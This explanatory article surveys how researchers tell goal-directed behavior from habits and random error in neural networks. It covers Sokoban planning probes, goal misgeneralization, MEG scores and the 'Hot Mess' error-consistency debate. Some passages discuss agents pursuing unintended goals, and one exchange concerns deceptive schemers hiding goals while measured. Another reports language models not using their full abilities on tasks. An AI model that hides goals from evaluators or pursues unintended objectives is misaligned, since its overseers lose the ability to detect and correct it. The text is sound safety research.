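# Combining internal evidence of planning with behavioral model comparison in neural networks

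## What are planning, search and goals in a neural network?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behavior from examples or rewards. Programmers don't write the rules a network follows, so nobody can look up the reason for a mistake in its code. Researchers can get behavioral evidence by studying a network's inputs and outputs, and internal evidence by studying the numbers it computes in between.

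Suppose engineers train a robot to leave a building by exit A, but it sometimes leaves by exit B. There are three possible explanations, and the robot's exit through B would look much the same under each. On the noisy-policy explanation, the robot mostly behaves as the engineers intended, but random error sometimes takes it through the wrong door. On the learned-habit explanation, training gave the robot a fixed tendency to turn left at the first junction, which in some buildings leads to B. On the goal-directed explanation, the robot's movements are aimed at reaching B, whether or not anyone intended that.

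The cause matters for predicting the next failure. If the engineers move exit B to the right-hand side of the building, a robot with the left-turning habit will still turn left and miss it, while a robot heading for B will go right and take a detour if someone blocks the corridor. A robot that only makes random errors will show neither pattern, just occasional mistakes. Statisticians compare such explanations using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another.

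The right repair also depends on the cause. More practice may fix random error, and training in buildings where left is the wrong way may fix the habit. If the robot is heading for B, better navigation could make matters worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make this point about a system that plans with two learned components, one that predicts how the world will change and one that scores the predicted results. Better predictions would normally reduce failures, but if the scoring is systematically biased, they only help the system plan more competently toward the wrong outcome.

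Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a real counterpart of the robot in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The agent could have been heading right or heading for the wall that stood next to the coin in training. To tell which, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the one that guided the agent's movement.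 Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In a capability failure, the agent is incompetent in the new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, so the robot's engineers would first have to check that it can still find exit A. Whether "move right" counts as a goal is debatable. An agent that dodges enemies is doing more than holding down one button, but it doesn't need to represent any destination to always run right.

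### Networks, policies and training

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterward. The network computes the results, called activations, anew for each input. In networks that process a grid, such as a game board, a layer's activations often form a stack of grids called channels, each with one number per position. Networks in this field vary widely in size. A much-studied one for the puzzle game Sokoban has 1.29 million weights, and one for chess has 109 million.

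A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Drawing actions at random from those probabilities is one source of noise, which researchers can remove by always taking the most probable action. In a game without chance, any mistake the system makes in a position will then recur every time it reaches that position.

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Some systems trained this way, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, have an explicit model of their world and a procedure for trying out moves in it. In model-free reinforcement learning, the network has no such model and learns from reward alone, so if it predicts the consequences of its actions, it must have learned to do so within its own layers.

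A language model is a network that takes in text and gives probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. It writes a paragraph by repeating that step. This procedure doesn't require it to determine the end of a sentence before writing the beginning, so researchers have to investigate whether it does.

### Plans, search and planners

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable and thinking ahead helps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They define search as generating several candidate plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. A system can therefore have a plan that no search produced.

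*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. A planner is a network, or part of one, that meets all three conditions. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the world. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because it would exclude model-free agents by definition, and they require only that the agent predict consequences in some way.

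How researchers define planning and search affects what they conclude about a network. Bush and colleagues studied the same network design as Taufeeque and colleagues, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, which repeats its computation several times before each move. Bush and colleagues conclude that it plans, by a process resembling a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues agree that it holds a plan which drives its moves, but report, with low confidence, that it does not search in their sense. They looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one, though they say the network may be searching with a method of evaluation they did not look for.

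Look-ahead means computing information about later moves or words in order to choose the present one. It is a weaker requirement than planning or search, since a system can look ahead along a single line of play without comparing it to others. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in roughly this way for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The paper studies the program's policy network alone, with its hand-built search turned off.

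None of these definitions includes what the plan is for. Ngo and colleagues add this by defining a policy as planning toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Their clearest illustration is PlaNet, an agent with a learned model of how its world changes and a learned model of reward. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, estimates the reward, and refines its choice. If its reward model reliably captures some desirable outcome, that outcome is its goal. In a single model-free network, any corresponding components would be somewhere in the activations, unlabeled.

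Plans, search and goals can come apart, as the robot shows:

- **A plan without search.** The robot has stored the route "forward, left, forward" and replays it in every building. It has a plan, since the later steps exist inside it before it takes them, but it compares nothing with anything. Its failures are those of a habit.
- **Search without an unintended goal.** The robot lists the possible routes to exit A on its floor plan, estimates their lengths, and takes the shortest. Someone has swapped the labels on the floor plan, so it arrives at B. An engineer who found the search procedure would be right that the robot plans, and wrong to infer that it was after B.
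- **A goal without an identifiable planner.** A radio beacon stands at exit B, and the robot always turns toward the stronger signal. In an open hall it reaches B from any starting point, and from a new one if somebody moves the beacon, although it never represents a future step.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a case comparable to the beacon robot. It studies a network, trained by Langosco and colleagues, that steers a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues predicted which with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes part. Always guessing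 the cheese gave 71.4%. They also found eleven channels that track the cheese's position, but they did not identify a process that forms and compares routes. So no one has shown that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on an objective it represents internally.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information out of a network's activations. The usual kind is linear, and makes its prediction from a sum of the activations, multiplied by learned weights, plus a constant. To look for a plan in Sokoban, Bush and colleagues recorded the activations at each square of the board and trained probes to predict in which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. They kept the probes small, the simplest having 160 parameters,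 so that the probes could compute little themselves. Matching probes trained on the raw picture of the board did far worse, which suggests that the agent had worked out the information and the probes were only reading it.

Activation patching changes the network while it runs. Researchers run it once on a normal input and once on an altered one, then repeat the normal run with some activations swapped for those from the altered run. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, the effect of a set of activations S is

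effect of S = M(normal run) − M(normal run with S replaced),

where M is a score such as the network's preference for the right answer. Jenner and colleagues applied this to chess positions. Their altered boards differed from the originals by one small change that affected the best move but that a weaker network mostly missed. Swapping the activations on the square where a piece would land two turns later, in one middle layer, cut Leela's preference for the correct move by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The same swap on most other squares did much less.

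Ablation removes activations, typically by setting them to zero. It needs a comparison, because damaging any part of a network may worsen its performance. In a second Sokoban study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) sorted the network's channels into 59 that seemed to store future paths and 37 that did not. Wiping what the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the others. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold the same information in a second place.

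Steering pushes a network's behavior in a chosen direction by changing its activations. Researchers add a vector v that represents some property to the activations h, scaled by a strength α, and let the network continue from h + αv. The vector can come from a trained probe or from the average difference between two groups of inputs. Mini and colleagues made a simpler change. They set one activation out of 32,768, in a channel that tracks the cheese, to a high value, and the mouse often went to the maze location that activation represented. Actually moving the cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in parts they had not found. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can also work through pathways that have little to do with how the network normally produces the behavior.

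Causal interventions such as patching, ablation and steering are needed because a probe alone cannot show that a network uses the information the probe detects. According to Barez and colleagues, the probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property, later layers may ignore the information, and a complex enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. This guards against an overpowerful probe but doesn't show that the network uses the information.

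Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe reads are the ones a model's answer depends on. They took a probe that reads truth and falsehood from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, and broke the activations down into 16,384 simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's own True or False answer was to each. The top 200 on each list had only 22 features in common, though chance would give two or three. Ablating shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. This was one probe in one model, but the probe was good, and most of its top features were not among those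 that most affected the answer.

The mismatch between what probes can read and what a network uses can also vary by layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision networks that count objects. In the early layers, swapping the activations on the objects changed the final count, although probes could barely read a count there. In the last layers, probes easily read the count from the same places, but the network no longer used it. A failed probe therefore does not show that a part of the network is unused. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming them by other means, such as intervention.

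Plans raise the same difficulty, since a system's next moves are often predictable from its surroundings. A probe might predict that the robot will leave by exit B only because it detects a junction where the robot always turns left. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore count a plan as causally represented only if a simple probe can read it and changing the activations changes the later actions to match. Even this test would not distinguish a goal from a habit, because overwriting "turn left" with "turn right" would also change the robot's path. A better test is to overwrite the destination and see whether the robot gets there through corridors that nobody specified, as the mouse often did when Mini and colleagues edited a single number.

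## What can behavior alone say about whether a failure served a goal?

Suppose the engineers cannot look inside the robot and have only a log of the exits it used. They can still ask how probable each explanation makes that log, and use Bayes' rule to update their opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how many times more probable one explanation was than another before the engineers read the log, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterward.

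The numbers in the robot example are invented. The building has four exits, and the robot should use A. It has failed ten times, ending at B eight times, at C once and at D once. On the noisy-policy explanation, a failure is equally likely to end at each of the three wrong exits, so the log has a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017. On the goal-directed explanation with B as the target, a failure ends at B with probability 0.8 and at C or D with probability 0.1 each, so the log has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0017. The likelihood ratio is about 99 in favor of the goal-directed explanation.

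That figure assumes that somebody named B as the target before seeing the log. If the engineers suspected only that the robot was pursuing one of the wrong exits, they have to average the log's probability over the three possible targets. The log would be very improbable if the target were C or D, so the average is about a third of the probability for B alone, and the ratio drops to about 33. If one such robot in a hundred pursues a wrong exit, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A ratio of 99 then raises the probability of a goal from 1% to 50%, and a ratio of 33 raises it to 25%.

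However, the engineers have not yet considered habit. In this building, turning left at the first junction leads to B. A robot with that habit and an occasional slip would also end its failures at B with probability 0.8 and at C or D with probability 0.1 each. The likelihood ratio between goal and habit is therefore exactly 1, and more runs in the same building won't change it. Here is the calculation with all three explanations:

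| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of the log | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy policy | 90% | 0.000017 | 8% |
| Learned habit of going to B | 9% | 0.0017 | 83% |
| Goal of reaching B | 1% | 0.0017 | 9% |

The goal is now nine times more probable than it was before the robot's first failure, but the habit is still nine times more probable than the goal. Psychologists have the same trouble telling goals from habits in people. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), an action may come from a goal, a habit or both, so its source is hard to infer from behavior alone.

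### Agents and devices

The robot calculation compares one particular goal with one particular habit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) sets up a more general comparison, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something by its mechanism and by its beliefs and desires. The paper describes a device by its input-output mapping, which gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. It describes an agent by what the agent optimizes, and derives the agent's actions from that goal and the agent's surroundings.

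They then average over many possible devices and many possible agents. If D is the average probability that the devices give to the observed actions, and G is the average probability that the agents give to them, then with equal priors

probability of an agent = G / (G + D).

Their illustration is a small grid world in which a triangle moves among walls and four colored balloons. A device in this world reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules, and the researchers also allow devices that sometimes deviate from their rule. There are four possible agents, one for each balloon. An agent usually takes a best move toward its balloon and sometimes errs, and the calculation averages over all error rates. The experimenters steered the triangle along different paths, with these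 results:

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, by hundreds of millions to one |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | Device, overwhelmingly |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to one |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, by almost 100,000 to one |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | Agent, if the calculation allows agents to change goals; otherwise device |
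| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a simple reactive rule is unlikely to get there even slowly.

The calculation classifies the random path as a device only because it has no third category. Neither the agent explanation nor the device explanation predicts the path well, but the device explanation does slightly better. A "device" here may therefore be a robot with a habit or one that makes random errors, and an engineer who wants to know which would need to split the category. The result also depends on which explanations the calculation includes. If it assumes that agents never change goals, it classifies the path with a change of goal as a device instead of an agent, even though the moves are the same.

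One could try to avoid this dependence by including every device that a computer program could describe and giving shorter programs more weight. But Orseau and colleagues point out that these devices would include programs that contain a goal and a general procedure for working out the best action. Describing an agent as a device would then add at most the length of that procedure to the description, however long the record of behavior grows. They suggest also penalizing slow programs, which weakens this effect. Simplicity may still not be enough to determine a system's preferences, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) claims in its title.

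A high probability of being an agent also doesn't mean that the system plans. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without search. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts much of its behavior. They would call such a system an agent even if it is entirely reactive.

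### Scoring how well a goal fits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than pure chance does. The goal is expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

To compute the score, they consider every level of success that a system pursuing the goal could have. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. Out of all these policies they pick the one that best predicts the actual behavior, and compare it with choosing at random:

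MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's real policy, π′ is one of the predicted policies, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor also gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing 50% for each direction gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

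The same formula applied to the robot's failures, with B as the goal, gives about 0.46 per failure. Ten failures give 4.6, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 99 found above. So in this case MEG is the evidence for a goal over noise, per decision. It has no term for habit, so the left-turning robot would get the same score.

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any candidate function achieves. The robot would then score 0.46 whether or not anyone had named B in advance, whereas the Bayesian calculation cut the ratio from 99 to 33 when no target was named. Someone who searches many possible goals for one that fits should therefore expect the score to overstate the evidence for that goal.

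"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, MEG, in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the agent must reach a corner without stepping off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. As more of the agent's moves were replaced with random ones, its MEG score fell toward zero. The score for the official goal also fell when the target area was enlarged, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it. When the method searched for a goal instead of being given one, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if those were its only goal.

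A system's MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, and that a system may score low because nobody measured the outcome it pursues. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar objection using the example of a mouse near a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it runs, so its best possible behavior does no better than random behavior, and whether it is "collecting black holes" depends on how the observer chooses to describe the world. MEG gives that mouse a score of zero, since MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system never scores above zero for an outcome it cannot affect. But the broader objection about the observer's choice of description still holds, and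 MacDermott and colleagues concede it.

A further complication is ability. A robot may miss exit A because it navigates badly, and counting its successes would then understate how hard it was trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by dividing what a system achieves by what it could have achieved with the abilities it has:

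GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with its abilities − random performance).

For example, suppose a robot reaches A 60% of the time, its navigation skills would allow 90%, and moving at random would achieve 25%. Its score is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. A score of 1 means that the robot makes full use of its abilities, even if it often fails.

Everitt and colleagues estimated language models' abilities by testing them on each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to stack the tallest two-block tower using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. It could repeat the measurements as often as it liked. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could find the height of a single block, then simulated how good a tower it would build with that accuracy. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height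 and building them despite random interruptions. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times each for every combination of task and number of blocks.

Most of the models did not use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, so the score may reflect something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

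We can't tell from a low score what the system was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short, which would work against careful measuring. A shortfall could come from such a competing goal, from a habit of measuring once, or from carelessness. Habit was also a problem when they tried using the number of measurements as a simpler gauge of effort. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could reflect either repetition or persistence.

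### Is consistent error evidence of a goal?

Another approach is to run a system many times on the same task and see whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with language models, splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. One proposed measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, each summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are pure scatter. On this account, high bias is associated with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and high variance with accidents.

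The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which was state of the art in the summer of 2025 but is well behind today's models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model feels about being disconnected. Most experiments collected at least 30 answers per question. Others trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

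In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This might be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts.

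The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose slightly, with a lot of noise. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew. In a summary they revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent, and the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

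The criticism came mainly from RobertM's LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objected that the word "incoherence" suggests much more than the ratio measures. A model with almost no error would count as highly incoherent if the remaining error was variance, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. He also argued that bias can come from a lack of ability rather than pursuit of a wrong goal, as it does in small networks that cannot follow the imitated procedure. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

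One criticism they did not accept was RobertM's complaint that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide a goal of their own. They replied that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome its makers did not want, and so would show up as bias. In a separate exchange with another commenter, RobertM wrote that deceptive schemers look "incoherent" but friendly while people are measuring them.

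The robot example suggests a further problem, which arises even when nothing is hidden. Suppose the ten failures are part of 100 runs, and the robot left by A in the other 90. The squared-error version of the calculation in *The Hot Mess of AI* gives the robot an error-incoherence of 92%, although eight of its ten failures ended at the same exit. If the failures had been spread evenly over B, C and D, the figure would have been 93%. The two figures are close because a robot that usually succeeds has little bias, and its occasional failures count as scatter, wherever they end. A goal that takes over in one run in ten would therefore look like a series of accidents. To find it, the engineers would have to examine the failures separately, as they did when they compared the explanations.

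*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support more of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of how the questions are built, whatever model answered them. The comparison within each question does not rule this out.

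A model that makes the same mistake 30 times is probably not erring at random, but the repetition does little to show that it is pursuing a goal rather than following a habit. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time without pursuing a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a key that opened nothing systematically influenced OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in one grid world. Either an unintended goal or a habit of fetching keys could explain this.

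Inconsistent behavior can also serve a goal. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy is often random, as in games where a predictable player loses. More simply, if the robot's goal were to avoid A, it could leave at random by B, C or D, and its choice among them would look like noise.

### Tests that separate a habit from a goal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what observers can learn by watching an agent, even under assumptions that favor the observers. The agent has a model of how its world works and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. It correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people observe it. The observers see all its actions, their effects, and the resulting utility.

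Observers may be unable to predict from an AI's past behavior what it will do in new conditions. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two models of the disease make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, but different predictions about what happens if another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the first treatment then succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. The AI's choice would depend on which model it believed, and its past behavior would not show which one that was.

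Observers can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every model that fits the AI's recorded behavior. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. If the AI learns that something about its environment has changed but not how, observers can never rule out any decision. If they have seen it behave competently in several environments, they can rule out more.

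These theorems concern beliefs and future choices, with the agent's utility known. In the case of a suspected unintended goal, the utility is the very thing in question. Bellot and colleagues show that if the agent pursues some hidden quantity, and observers assume nothing about how it relates to the one they can see, they can infer nothing about its choices in a new environment. If they can assume that the two usually go together, they recover some limits, though wider ones. An engineer who has watched the robot in one building is in a similar position, and needs to see it in other buildings, chosen so that the explanations disagree about what it will do:

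| Test | Random error | Habit of turning left | Goal of reaching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it again in the same building | Wrong exits in equal shares | Mostly B | Mostly B |
| Swap the positions of B and C | Wrong exits in equal shares | Mostly C, which is now on the left | Mostly B |
| Block the usual corridor to B | Wrong exits in equal shares | Stops, or ends up wherever the next turns lead | Takes another route to B |
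| Remove whatever makes B worth reaching | Wrong exits in equal shares | Still mostly B | Stops going to B |

Suppose the engineers swap B and C, and the next failure ends at B. That outcome has a probability of 0.8 under the goal hypothesis and 0.1 under the habit hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 8 in favor of the goal. A second failure at B raises it to 64. After ten failures in the old building, the odds were nine to one for the habit. The two failures in the altered building change them to about seven to one for the goal. Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they let their CoinRun agent walk through the end wall.

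Such a test counts as evidence only against the habits its designers considered. A robot that had learned to follow the sign over door B would pass the swap without pursuing a goal beyond the next sign. A test that blocks the corridor is harder to pass by habit, because the robot must find a route it was never trained to take. After several such tests, any habit that still fits the robot's behavior must be so elaborate that it deserves a lower prior, and eventually it becomes hard to distinguish from a goal.

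The last test in the table, outcome devaluation, is the standard one in psychology. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains its logic. A person or animal learns an action that earns an outcome, and the experimenter then makes the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops because it was done to get the outcome, while a habitual action continues because a cue triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

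The paper proposes two ways to devalue an outcome for a language-model agent that has learned from rewards. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without mentioning it, or can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Telling the agent is quicker, but the result is harder to interpret, because the announcement also changes the text the model responds to, and that change alone might stop a habit triggered by the old text. The paper also cautions that devaluation tasks are simple enough to be solved in many ways.

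A more basic requirement of devaluation is that the experimenter must know which outcome to devalue. If the robot goes to B to charge, unplugging the charger there should stop it. If it goes there for a reason the engineers haven't thought of, unplugging the charger will change nothing, and they may wrongly conclude that the robot is acting out of habit.

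## What was found inside networks that play Sokoban?

The engineers in the robot example could change the building and watch what happened. Researchers who study networks that play Sokoban can also read and overwrite the networks' activations. They have produced one of the most detailed accounts of how a network of this size chooses its actions.

### The puzzle and the network

A standard level is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. A box in a corner can never come out, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it. A box against a long straight wall can slide along it but never leave it. Boxes also block each other and the player, so a level can become unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means nobody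 knows a method that solves all large levels quickly.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that almost all of this work examines. Its three layers keep a grid of activations that matches the grid of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. It carries its activations over from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation it began earlier. After the last tick, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

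The network's training was model-free. The research organization FAR.AI trained a version that earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

After a billion moves of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of the easiest kind. Another design, with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves, solved 84%. Although the DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, its solve rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

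Guez and colleagues proposed testing for planning without relying on a network's inner workings. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. To check the last criterion, they froze the player at the start of a level for up to ten steps while the network kept computing. On medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts, the solve rate rose by about 5%. A simpler network with memory did not improve.

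Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six such thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. In one of these levels, it began by moving a box one square to the right, and then blocked a second box while pushing a third to its target. With six thinking steps, it put the boxes away in an order that left room for all of them.

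This only hints at planning, because extra time would also help a network that simply needed several passes to take in the whole board. Bush and colleagues note more generally that other mechanisms could produce planning-like behavior, so they looked inside the network.

### Reading the plan with probes

Besides probes for the direction in which a box would next be pushed off each square, Bush and colleagues trained probes for the direction from which the player would next step onto that square. Either answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depended on what the network went on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game.

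Probes reading the raw board improved a lot when they could see a 3 by 3 patch instead of a single square, while probes reading the network's activations hardly improved. So the network had already gathered the relevant information from the surrounding squares and stored the result at the square itself.

When the probes' readings are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, with more in the player's route than in the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues watched these routes change from tick to tick. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the closest target. Pushing the box there would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Over the next ticks, the activations came to represent a longer route that kept the corridor open. In another level, the network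 first routed two boxes to the same target, although one of them could not reach any other target. A few ticks later, it had routed the other box to a different target.

The routes grew from both ends, and several grew at once. Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search. When they added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a game, the network formed a new route. It also formed routes on boards from which they had removed the player, though on some of these boards the routes later vanished, and nobody has explained why.

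These examples come from levels that the researchers built by hand to make the plans easy to see, so they illustrate the process but don't show how common it is. Bush and colleagues also made two broader measurements. For the first, they froze the player for five steps in 1,000 games and scored the probes at each of the 15 extra ticks. They used F1, a score that is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and has few false positives. The score rose over the ticks, so the stored routes came to match the later moves more closely. For the second, they saved a copy of the network after every million moves of early training. Copies whose activations better predicted their future moves also gained more from thinking time.

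To test whether the routes drive the network's behavior, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long path. The network normally takes the short path. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short path, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level using the long path. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

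| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors also often succeeded, probably because each level has only two routes, and anything that disrupts the short one can make the network take the other. Their success varied widely from one vector to the next. The gap is still large, especially in the third layer.

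Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. They took 24,000 situations from standard hard levels and made the smallest change to the activations that would make a probe read a different direction at a square. Then they checked whether the network's behavior changed to match. They did the same for three other kinds of information:

| What the probe reads | F1 of the probe | Behavior follows the change, on average | Behavior follows the change, best case |
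|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next push | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's next step | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
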